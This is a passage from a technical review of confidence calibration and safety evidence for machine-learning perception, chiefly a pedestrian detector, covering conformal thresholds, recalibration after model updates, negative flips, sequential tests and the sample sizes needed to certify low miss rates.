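With 500 calibration frames from 25 drives, 20 per drive, and a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same drive, the effective sample size is 500 ÷ 10.5, or about 48. The standard deviation of the coverage rises from one percentage point to about three. If the drives themselves are exchangeable, the engineers can restore the guarantee for a random frame from a new drive by picking one random frame from each calibration drive. The 95% threshold is then the highest of the 25 scores.

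Patel and Jung tested whether thresholds for lidar detection still met their limit on wrong detections when moved between near and far objects, clear weather and rain, and the two datasets. When they counted every frame as independent, 168 of 240 tests gave a clear answer. When they counted each recording as one independent sample instead, only 5 did. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, and selecting a threshold for a 1% limit takes at least 299 independent recordings.

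The same problem arises in cytometry, where the wrapper used 2.3 million calibration events from only 33 blood samples. For one test sample, the wrapper's range for the share of natural killer cells was too narrow to include the true value. Dependence between cells from the same sample may have contributed, according to the cytometry study.

Successive frames can also help, since they give a detector several chances to recognise the same object. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* tested this on traffic signs. The researchers started with 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached a sign, and added simulated rain, haze, dirt, a steamed-up lens and other problems. The wrapper stores the model's answers for the current sign and takes a majority vote. Its decision tree can use the share of answers that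 agree with the vote, the total certainty of those answers, the number of different answers, and the number of frames so far.

Over series of ten frames, voting reduced the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. It made no difference in the first two frames, but at the tenth frame the error rate was 3.69%.

Multiplying the uncertainties of separate frames assumes that the frames err independently. Two frames with a 10% chance of error each would then have a combined chance of 1%, which is too low if the same raindrop spoiled both. In the experiment, multiplication made the estimates badly overconfident. The time-series wrapper avoids this assumption by counting how often the combined answer was wrong, and its measured overconfidence rounded to zero. For 65.9% of cases, it gave an error bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence.

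That bound may still be too low. The calibration data came from 392 series of real photographs, which the researchers copied 28 times with different simulated conditions. If only the 392 series counted as independent, even a perfect record would give a bound of about 1.7%. The simulated conditions add some information, but 28 versions of one approach to a sign provide less than 28 separate approaches would.

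### A consistency check from satellite navigation

A satellite receiver can detect a faulty signal by checking whether all its distance measurements fit a single position. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, applied the same idea to an aircraft's camera. Their network finds the four corners of a runway in the image and gives an uncertainty for each coordinate. The system then works out which aircraft position and orientation fit the corners best, projects the known runway corners back into the image, and measures the remaining gaps:

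test value = Σ (gap ÷ predicted uncertainty)²

This is a simplified form, since the full calculation also accounts for fitting the aircraft's position to the same corners. Fitting position and orientation uses up six of the corners' eight coordinates, leaving two for checking. A large test value means no plausible position fits all the corners.

Valentin and colleagues tested the check by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, and the faulty cases separated clearly from normal ones. They trained the network on about 10,000 images and validated it on 1,261. They caution that its behaviour on real-world images needs further study.

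The procedure moved from satellite distances to pixel coordinates, but it needed new geometry and a new error model. It is not fully black-box, because the network itself produces the uncertainties. These were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. The check also fails when errors move together, because if the network shifted every corner in the same direction, a slightly different aircraft position could fit them all. Pedestrians do not have a known shape and location like a runway, so a vehicle could use this check more easily on buildings or road markings from a map.

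### Several sensors and a shared cause

Adding sensors seems a natural remedy for a weak one. For the five independent 90% sensors in the calculation by Bloomfield and colleagues, the majority is right when at least three are:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 99.1%

Now suppose it rains heavily 10% of the time and each sensor is then right only 60% of the time. To keep its overall average at 90%, each must be right 93.3% of the time in dry weather. Even if the sensors err independently within each kind of weather, the majority does worse overall:

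| | Each sensor right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Dry weather (90% of the time) | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Heavy rain (10% of the time) | 60% | 68.3% |
| Overall | 90% | 96.6% |

The majority is now wrong 3.4% of the time instead of 0.9%, and almost all its errors happen in the rain. If, in rain, each sensor were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than using one sensor.

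Bloomfield and colleagues are less worried about rain than about gaps in the training data. They expect errors in rain to be inconsistent, so the system can detect them, whereas all the sensors may miss an object that was absent from training. The example partly supports them. At 60% accuracy, the five sensors disagree in about 91% of rainy frames, and all five are wrong in only 1%. A guard that slows the vehicle whenever the sensors disagree would catch most of the errors that a vote would miss, but it would also be triggered in 29% of dry frames.

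Using a camera, lidar and radar together should help more than using five cameras, because low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. But different hardware does not guarantee independent errors. If the manufacturer creates its lidar labels by copying boxes from camera images, pedestrians the labellers overlooked in the images will be missing from both training sets. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for evidence identifying possible shared causes of error and arguments that these do not occur, or at least a limit on how strongly the errors depend on each other. For the pedestrian detector, that means recording from all the sensors on the same drives and counting how often they miss the same person.

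### Ageing and replacement

Data from the same sensor can change over time. Scratches blur a camera image, a weakening laser produces fewer lidar points, and a minor collision can knock a radar unit out of alignment. Sensor calibration may correct the alignment, but it does not restore lost points or show whether the confidence threshold is still right. Frames collected from new sensors to calibrate confidence therefore become less representative every year.

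A wrapper can include the sensor's condition as a quality factor, as the traffic-sign study did with dirt and condensation on the lens. For lidar, the engineers could record how many points come back from an empty stretch of road. If the oldest sensor has been in use for a year, they can't count errors for older ones, so the wrapper's scope check should treat greater ages as outside the tested range.

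Patel and Jung propose studying whether a monitor could detect changes from the confidence scores alone, without labels. Their results suggest that it would detect some changes and miss others. Between nuScenes and KITTI, the typical score for right boxes fell by almost half, which such a monitor should detect. Between clear weather and rain, the typical scores moved by at most 0.03, so the monitor would probably miss the change, even though the average share of wrong boxes among those accepted rose from 9% to 17%.

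Numbers measured in pixels can change their meaning even when the new sensor is another camera rather than a lidar. If the new camera has twice the resolution in each direction, a 51-pixel interval covers half the angle it did before, and a patch of 10 by 10 pixels hides a quarter of the area it did. Shrinking the images to the old size fixes both problems but leaves differences in colour, noise and exposure.

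The manufacturer could reduce the labelling work by mounting both cameras on the same vehicles for a time. It could then copy most labels from the old images to the new ones after correcting for the cameras' positions. People would still need to check for pedestrians who are visible only in the new images, because the copied labels would omit them and any that the model missed would not be counted.

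## What must be checked again after a model update

Monthly retraining doesn't change the camera, so the manufacturer can keep its images, its labels and its definition of a small alteration. Retraining changes only the network that turns images into scores, but this can make the old threshold less safe even when the detector becomes more accurate.

### A more accurate network with lower coverage

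The simplified detector has three possible answers and a 95% coverage target. Its January network is right on 880 of 1,000 test frames. The conformal threshold is 0.82, so a prediction set includes every answer with an output of at least 0.18. On 70 of the 120 frames the network gets wrong, the true answer still has an output that high, so the set includes it. Coverage is (880 + 70) ÷ 1,000, or 95%.

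The February network is right on 900 of 1,000 frames, but it is more often confidently wrong. It gives the true answer a score of at least 0.18, January's threshold, on only 10 of its 100 wrong frames. With that threshold, coverage falls to (900 + 10) ÷ 1,000, or 91%.

To repair this, the engineers run the February network on the 500 calibration frames, rank the scores again and take the 476th. Suppose it is now 0.94, which lowers the minimum output to 0.06:

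| | January network, old threshold | February network, old threshold | February network, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| Average answers per set | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.38 |
| Frames on which the vehicle slows | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The update improves accuracy, and before recalibration the guard, which slows the vehicle whenever a set has more than one answer, is triggered far less often. Recalibration restores the average coverage, but the vehicle then slows on 30% of frames, compared with 20% in January. The manufacturer could reasonably keep the January network.

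The engineers may not need new labels for this. They can run the stored calibration frames through the new network, as long as the frames still represent the streets where the vehicle drives and nobody has used them to train or choose that network.

### Old thresholds on retrained language models

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) measured the same effect on language models in *Continual Calibration*. They fine-tuned five models from the Pythia, Llama-3 and Mistral families on one task after another and kept the original conformal thresholds, which were set for 90% coverage. Across the classification tasks, coverage fell by 20.6 percentage points on average and accuracy by 5.4. In the most extreme case, coverage dropped from 92% to 61% while accuracy stayed within three points of its initial value.

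In one experiment, the change in accuracy explained only 18% of the variation in lost coverage, while the shift in the score distribution explained 89%. An accuracy test is therefore a poor way to decide whether a threshold needs refitting.

The largest drop, from 87% to 34%, is weaker evidence than it looks because it came from a three-choice task on which the model was right only 30% of the time, no better than guessing. The paper is also a preprint, and two of its tables give different accuracy losses for what appears to be the same experiment.

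Refitting worked well. With 200 held-out examples per task, the average loss of coverage fell to 1.5 points. The choice of examples mattered, as the results for Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence of tasks show:

| Threshold | Coverage lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 33.1 |
| One threshold, fitted on the latest task | 12.8 |
| One threshold, fitted on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| A separate threshold for each task | 1.8 |

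A manufacturer that recalibrated only on the latest month's images could make a similar mistake.

A threshold reused after an update without recalibration may lose only a little coverage. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, prove a limit on this loss. For small errors, the limit grows with the square root of the new model's training error, so cutting that error to a quarter only halves the limit. But they define the error as a distance from the true probabilities, which are unknown for street scenes, so recalibrating is probably easier than showing that the limit is small.

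### The same test for attribution-based confidence

Attribution-based confidence has no fitted formula, so the engineers can compute it for the February network at once. The guard still needs a threshold, and the error rate at that threshold can change. Suppose the guard accepts answers with a stability score above 0.8:

| | January network, threshold 0.8 | February network, threshold 0.8 | February network, threshold 0.93 |
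|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 830 | 860 | 740 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Remaining error rate | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Remaining accuracy rate | 83% | 86% | 74% |

If the safety case claims a remaining error rate of at most 2%, that claim no longer holds after the update, even though the score's definition has not changed. Only labelled frames would reveal this. The formula needs no recalibration, but a guard that depends on the score needs further testing. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise caution that evidence may still be needed to validate the score.

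Scores can also change on images that the new network still classifies correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which a network classifies an image correctly but has become easier to fool with small changes to it. If attribution-based alterations have a similar effect, the score for such an image will fall and the vehicle will slow unnecessarily. Slowing unnecessarily is safer than missing a pedestrian, but the lower score still changes the remaining accuracy rate.

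### Different kinds of update

"Update" covers changes of very different sizes, and each one invalidates different evidence:

| Update | What engineers can usually keep | What they must check again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on similar data | Labels, interface, quality factors | Thresholds, error counts, newly introduced errors |
| New architecture | Labels, operating conditions | The same, plus the attribution method, the amount of alteration and the running time |
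| Compression for other hardware | Labels, training records | Thresholds and error counts on the compressed network |
| Changed output format | The network, if only the format changed | All software that reads the score, and the threshold unless an exact conversion exists |
| Continual learning | The recalibration procedure | Everything measured on an earlier state of the network |

Compression is easy to overlook because the model hasn't been retrained. Engineers often store a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on a cheaper chip, and this can shift its outputs slightly. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models with twelve combinations of number format and temperature. Temperature divides the raw outputs before softmax, so a low temperature makes the scores more extreme.

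With a 90% coverage target, a threshold fitted on the temperature and number format in use gave 90.2% coverage on a hard set of exam questions. Thresholds fitted on the other eleven combinations of temperature and number format gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst. Because both settings varied, the experiment doesn't show how much coverage compression alone would lose. The effect also varied widely, and on some other tasks thresholds fitted on different settings gave coverage above the target.

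Changing the temperature can change which answers pass a score threshold, even when the network and its first choice stay the same. If "pedestrian" and "clear road" are the only two answers, and the raw output for "pedestrian" is 2 lower, then "pedestrian" scores 0.12 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the gap doubles to 4 and the score falls to 0.02, so a rule that admits every answer scoring at least 0.10 now excludes "pedestrian".

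As a cautious remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser also fitted a threshold for each combination and used the largest one everywhere. This restored coverage in nearly every case but produced larger prediction sets. A manufacturer with three versions of its vehicle computer could do the same, or keep a separate threshold for each.

If an updated interface reports confidence as 80 instead of 0.8, the engineers can convert the threshold exactly, but a guard that still compares the score with 0.8 will accept almost everything. With language models, asking for confidence in a different format can change the answer. When *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) asked models for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, Llama-3-8B left out the required label so often that only 26% of its replies were usable, compared with at least 99% for the other models.

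Changing the wording of a prompt can also make recalibration necessary. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a 10% limit on errors and then changed the prompt. The old threshold kept errors at 7.8% when the prompt used academic phrasing, but errors exceeded the limit when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Recalibration reduced them to 6.7%.

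Continual learning, in which a model keeps training while in use, is the hardest case because there is no fixed version to test. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) handles this by certifying the threshold again after adaptation. Engineers must also decide which error rate to certify, because the conformal guarantee covers how often the prediction set misses the correct answer over all inputs, not how often accepted answers are wrong. In the paper's tests on shifted data, two models with ordinary conformal sets answered 53.6% and 73.8% of inputs, and 24.5% and 12.1% of those answers, respectively, were wrong.

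### Errors that an update introduces

The February network's gain of 20 correct answers could come from 50 repaired errors and 30 new ones. Researchers call the new errors negative flips. They matter for safety because drivers, engineers and other software may have come to rely on the old network being right in those cases.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found in *Positive-Congruent Training* that negative flips appear even when only the random starting values of training change. Two copies of the same network trained on ImageNet were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were new errors, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy. Even switching from AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, to a modern one introduced new errors on 3% of images.

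Adding data doesn't prevent negative flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate of them when developers start from the same pretrained model and train it on the old and new data together, which is close to what the manufacturer does every month.

Developers can train a new model to make fewer negative flips, which are errors on inputs that the old model got right. Yan and colleagues penalised the new network when its outputs differed from the old one's, with a heavier penalty on images that the old network got right. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, and overall accuracy barely changed. The method might also keep the scores closer to their old scale, but the engineers would have to test that.

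Checking only the cases where the old network had low confidence would miss some new errors. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that confident, correct predictions can also become wrong after an update.

In a study of five updates of open language models, Sheng and Lu (2026), *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found that low confidence in the new model was a weak predictor of its new errors when all questions were included. The AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.63, partly because low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong. On multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.85, but a system in use doesn't know which questions those are.

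Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In their best example, a set of 164 programming problems, this caught 29% of the new errors and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems. In the other examples, going back to the old model did not clearly correct more answers than it spoiled. A vehicle that ran both networks would face the same trade-off and would need more computing power.

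### Why one test set wears out

Suppose the February network misses 6 of the 300 pedestrians in the manufacturer's test sample. The engineers study those six, add similar images to the training data, and retrain until the network finds all 300. The same result on a fresh sample would support a miss rate below 1%, but this one does not, because the engineers trained the network to fix those six failures and it may still miss as many as before among any other 300 pedestrians.

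Testing several networks can weaken the evidence even if nobody looks at the images. A network with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of finding all 300. If the engineers test ten such networks and their misses are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck, and the engineers would then ship it.

A calibration set may be unreliable for checking an updated model if its earlier results influenced the update. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) compares reusing 1,200 calibration cases at every stage of a decision process with giving each stage a separate set of 400. The paper's guarantee does not apply to the reused set, because thresholds fitted on it decide which cases the later stages learn from. The same problem arises in monthly retraining if January's calibration results influence how engineers train the February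 network. Separate sets avoid this, but because each has a third as many cases, coverage varies about 1.7 times as much.

Engineers who can draw fresh calibration samples may be tempted to keep whichever threshold suits them best. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that two hospitals calibrating the same frozen model on their own data will get different thresholds, and considers the effect of selective recalibration. If the manufacturer drew five calibration sets of 500 frames and kept the threshold that slowed the vehicle least, average coverage would be about 94% instead of 95%. The engineers should therefore decide in advance which sample they will use.

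### Sequential tests and online recalibration

With an ordinary test, the engineers must fix the sample size before they start. If they check after every pedestrian and stop as soon as the result looks good, they will pass bad networks too often. A sequential test allows repeated checking.

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the engineers could start with a score of 1. Each pedestrian the network finds multiplies the score by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009, and each miss multiplies it by 0.1. Each factor is the probability of that result at a miss rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at 1%. If the true miss rate is 1% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the engineers can stop testing and accept the network once the score reaches 20. This takes 332 pedestrians if there are no misses, slightly more than the 299 needed for a test of fixed size, and each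 miss adds about 255 pedestrians.

The test assumes that the pedestrians come from independent situations and that the network stays the same. After an update, the score goes back to 1.

Online conformal methods drop the assumption of exchangeability and adjust the threshold continually. Gibbs and Candès introduced the best-known version, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. After each case, it changes the permitted miss rate:

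α_new = α_old + γ × (α_target − miss)

γ is the step size, and miss is 1 if the last set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.05 points. Over a long run, the average miss rate must approach 5%, even if the network changes.

This is attractive for continual learning, but it has two drawbacks for a vehicle. The method needs the true answer soon after each prediction, and a vehicle that drives past an undetected pedestrian may never receive it. The method also becomes less cautious after easy stretches. After 400 successes in a row on a sunny road, the permitted miss rate would rise from 5% to 25%, and the vehicle could enter a dark street with a much looser threshold. The long-run average would still be correct, because misses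 on the dark street would offset the easy frames before it.

### Regression tests and phased roll-out

A regression test runs the old and new networks on the same library of cases and compares the results case by case. It is good at finding specific things that an update has broken. The library should include past failures, rare situations and cases where a mistake would be especially dangerous. Because these cases are not a random sample, a 99% pass rate can't be used to estimate the error rate on the road.

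When a model can give different answers to the same input, the engineers also need to know how much one version's answers vary between runs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, measured this by running the same version twice. Changing the version altered which answers were in the top 30% by 12 to 35 percentage points more than repeating the run did. But the older Mistral model's grades varied so much between runs that much of its apparent change was noise.

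After the regression test, the manufacturer can run the February network in the background on existing vehicles while the January network stays in control. People then label only the frames on which the two disagree. If the new network corrects 50 errors and introduces 30 in 1,000 frames, those 80 labels are enough to show that accuracy has risen by two percentage points. If both networks make the same mistake on another 70 frames, those frames go unlabelled, so the engineers still need a random labelled sample to measure the total error rate.

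The next phase might put the new network in control of ten vehicles for 100 hours each. This would quickly expose a gross fault, but a fault that happens once in 10,000 hours would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in those 1,000 hours. Monthly updates leave little time to collect more. The old network's hours on the road are at best indirect evidence about the new one.

A phased roll-out also needs a way to return vehicles to the previous network. The manufacturer should store each network with its own threshold and error counts. If a vehicle returned to the January network but kept February's threshold, it would be using a combination nobody had tested.

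### Hosted language models

A company that uses a language model through a provider's interface may not control when the model is updated, or even know that it has been. Such a company often estimates confidence by repeated sampling, which means asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. This needs only the model's replies, but the score depends on how varied the provider makes them.

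Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. If the provider halves the temperature, the first answer's share rises to 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. Agreement rises from 0.70 to 0.84, but the most common answer is no more likely to be right.

Further training can have a similar effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) followed four open models through training on human or machine preferences. Overconfidence rose by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling, which fits a new temperature on labelled examples, removed most of the change in calibration. A company can use this fix only if it has noticed the update and can see the model's output probabilities.

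Measurements of newer models don't point in one direction:

- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103.
- *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models gave answers more consistent with their stated confidence, at least with the prompts that the researchers had designed.
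- *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 for most answers and was right on about 82% of them. Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to calibrated.

A company that accepted answers rated above 90 would therefore get a very different error rate after switching from one of these models to another. The same could happen between two versions from one provider. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of versions on essay scoring and found a clear change in agreement in four. Agreement improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6.

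Version pinning means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of a name that the provider can reassign to a new one. It prevents most unexpected changes, but providers retire old versions and may change the software or number format behind a version without changing its name. During the essay study, the provider restricted access to Sonnet 4. The researchers noticed within hours because they regularly sent fixed test prompts, known as canaries, at a temperature of 0.

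More sensitive checks use the probabilities of the output words. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) could detect a single step of fine-tuning this way, but only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a statistical test of whether the model is still the same, which can err by raising a false alarm or missing a change.

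If the company detects a change, it has reason to doubt its old threshold, but it can't work out the new one from the detection alone. It would need to recalibrate on a private set of labelled questions, and it would have to stop using the old threshold until it had run them.

### Rules on changes planned in advance

Regulators have begun to let companies agree on some updates with them in advance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls such an agreement a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and can then make the authorised changes without submitting another application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The FDA published final guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025),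 dates from August 2025.

According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a predetermined change control plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also sets out when a change still requires a new submission. Knobbe Martens point out that the guidance is not legally enforceable.

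Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act has a comparable rule. A high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change is not substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For other systems, Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

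Neither set of rules would apply directly to the pedestrian detector, because the FDA's covers medical devices and the AI Act leaves road vehicles mostly to separate type-approval law. The manufacturer could still borrow the format. Its plan might permit monthly retraining of the same architecture on images from the same towns if the engineers refit the threshold on held-out frames, the remaining error rate stays at or below 2% by day and by night, and the retrained model passes the regression test. A new architecture or the move to lidar would fall outside the plan and need a separate review.

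## How much evidence a confidence claim needs

After each update, the manufacturer has to show again how often the detector misses pedestrians. The number of pedestrians it needs depends mainly on how low a miss rate it wants to claim. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding all of n independent pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ, the 5% chance of passing used in the earlier example of 300 pedestrians, gives the smallest sample:

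n = ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, this is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999), or 29,956 pedestrians without a miss. Suppose the manufacturer makes a separate claim for each of 20 situations, such as dry days and wet nights, and updates the network 12 times a year:

| Miss rate to rule out | Pedestrians in one test | Pedestrians in a year of 240 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 149 | 35,760 |
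| 1 in 100 | 299 | 71,760 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 718,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 7.2 million |

Checking 7.2 million pedestrians at ten seconds each would take one person 20,000 hours, roughly a year's work for ten to twelve people. Finding that many pedestrians may be harder than labelling them, because each one counts only once, however many frames they appear in, and few people walk on wet nights.

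Good detectors can also fail this test. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, has a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 29,956 pedestrians. If it has that miss rate in all 20 situations, it will pass all 20 tests only about once in 400 attempts. The engineers could decide in advance to allow one miss per test, but each test would then need about 47,400 pedestrians.

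The formula doesn't depend on how the confidence score works, so an engineer who uses attribution-based confidence needs as many labelled pedestrians as one who uses a deep ensemble. Reusing a black-box method saves the work of designing and installing a new score, but it doesn't reduce the testing. Testing a claim of 1 in 50 is cheap enough to repeat every month, but testing a claim of 1 in 10,000 probably costs far more than designing and installing the score. Testing every new network on the same stored pedestrians would cut the yearly total to about 600,000, but only while nobody uses the results to train or choose a network.

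### Certifying a black box by sampling

A computer can make altered copies of an image much faster than people can label new ones. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose to certify models this way. A regulator sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of input changes that the model must tolerate. The developer then applies two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need the model's output scores but not its internal workings:

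1. Draw random images from one category, such as "pedestrian", and keep those that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many randomly altered copies of each image, and record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer on each copy.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and rescale them if they do not.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that an altered copy of the image will cause an error.
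5. Average the probabilities over all the images and add a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the total is no higher than the regulator's limit.

Levy and Perl support RoMA with experiments from earlier work. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with about 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. In a test on language models with random spelling errors, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%, even though the scores did not follow a normal distribution. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for estimating failure rates of a few percent, but it is 1.7 million times the limit in Levy and Perl's own case study, a failure rate of one in a billion.

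The case study describes how a developer would certify an emergency braking system against glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. It gives no sample size, measured failure rate or finished certificate. Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept and leave a full test on a real system to future work.

They take the margin in the last step from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average. For values between 0 and 1 and a margin of t, the sample size is:

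n = ln(1/δ) ÷ (2t²)

Levy and Perl point out that a developer can calculate n in advance for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they do not give the result. Even if the measured average is zero, the margin must be no more than one in a billion, so n is ln(100) ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. The zero-failure formula requires far fewer:

| Claim | Zero-failure formula | Hoeffding's inequality |
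|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100, at 95% confidence | 299 | 14,979 |
| Below 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence | 29,956 | about 150 million |
| Below 1 in a billion, at 99% confidence | about 4.6 billion | about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At 1,000 images per second, processing 4.6 billion images would take 53 days, and processing 2.3 × 10¹⁸ would take about 73 million years. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many images because it has to hold for any average, including 50%, where samples vary most. The zero-failure formula requires fewer because samples vary much less when failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, but describe this as a risk of rejecting safe models. At one in a billion, no developer could collect enough images to certify any model with it.

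The developer can check the fitted curve's shape only where there are data, and has to assume it for the rare failures that matter. On a normal distribution, an event with a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean, while the highest of 1,000 altered copies will typically be a little over three standard deviations away.

The case study also sets its limit per hour of operation, while the procedure estimates failures per altered image. A camera that takes ten frames per second produces 36,000 frames in an hour, so the two rates are very different. A more serious problem for the pedestrian detector is that the procedure keeps only images that the network classifies correctly. If the network misses every pedestrian in a dark coat, the calculation excludes all of those images. The certificate is therefore evidence that correct answers are stable, but it doesn't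 show that the miss rate is low.

A developer can run the same procedure with the same limits on an updated network, but Levy and Perl require a new certificate after any material update.

*Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) also assumes a normal distribution to reduce the amount of testing. The method fits the distribution to a classifier's scores and calculates an estimated upper bound on the error rate. In one simulation, the classifier got 6 of 200 cases wrong (3%), and the bound was 7.3%. Counting the errors without assuming a distribution gives an upper bound of about 6% at 95% confidence, so the assumption did not tighten the bound there. It should help more when errors are rarer, but then the bound again depends on a part of the distribution with no data. When the method was applied to breast cancer samples, the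 scores were normally distributed for malignant samples but not for benign ones.

### Failure rates observed in operation

Some safety engineers would rather base the safety case mainly on evidence from operation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, note that the standards UL 4600 and IEC 61508 explicitly encourage such evidence. Its main attraction is that it comes from the streets where the vehicle drives and includes each kind of situation as often as the vehicle meets it.

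Those proportions can change the answer a lot. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, defines reliability as the error rate in each part of the input space, weighted by how often the system will encounter that part. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it misses 3%. A vehicle that encounters 90% of its pedestrians by day will miss 1.4%, and one that encounters 90% of them at night will miss 4.6%. According to Zhao and colleagues, ordinary test sets rarely match the inputs a system encounters in operation.

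A detector's accuracy can also depend on where the images were taken. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a traffic light detector whose average precision, a common accuracy measure, was 0.85 on German images but 0.51 on American images and 0.55 on Brazilian ones.

Records from the road are often too coarse to support a claim about one component. In a disengagement, a test vehicle hands control back to its driver. The best manufacturer's rate of disengagements in California fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the public data do not include road types. The technology also changed between years, and drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a vehicle. A camera error that another component corrected may not appear in the records.

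In shadow mode, a new network runs in the background while another one drives, as in a phased roll-out. This gives more detailed records, but the engineers still have to find out which answers were wrong. A pedestrian the network missed in one frame may be obvious two seconds later, or in the lidar data. But if no sensor detected the pedestrian before they walked away, the log won't show the miss.

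Shadow mode also collects common cases much faster than rare ones. If 1,000 vehicles each pass 30 different pedestrians a day, the fleet has 30,000 encounters a day. A situation that occurs in one of every 1,000 encounters would take 1,000 days to reach 30,000, and by then the manufacturer would have replaced the network more than 30 times.

### Separate estimates for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a method for combining field data without hiding rare situations. Engineers divide the operational design domain by factors such as rain, wind and time of day, which gives eight situations if each of these three has two values. The method keeps a separate estimate for each situation and updates it as new cases arrive.

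The estimates use subjective logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For a situation in which the detector found r people and missed s:

- belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

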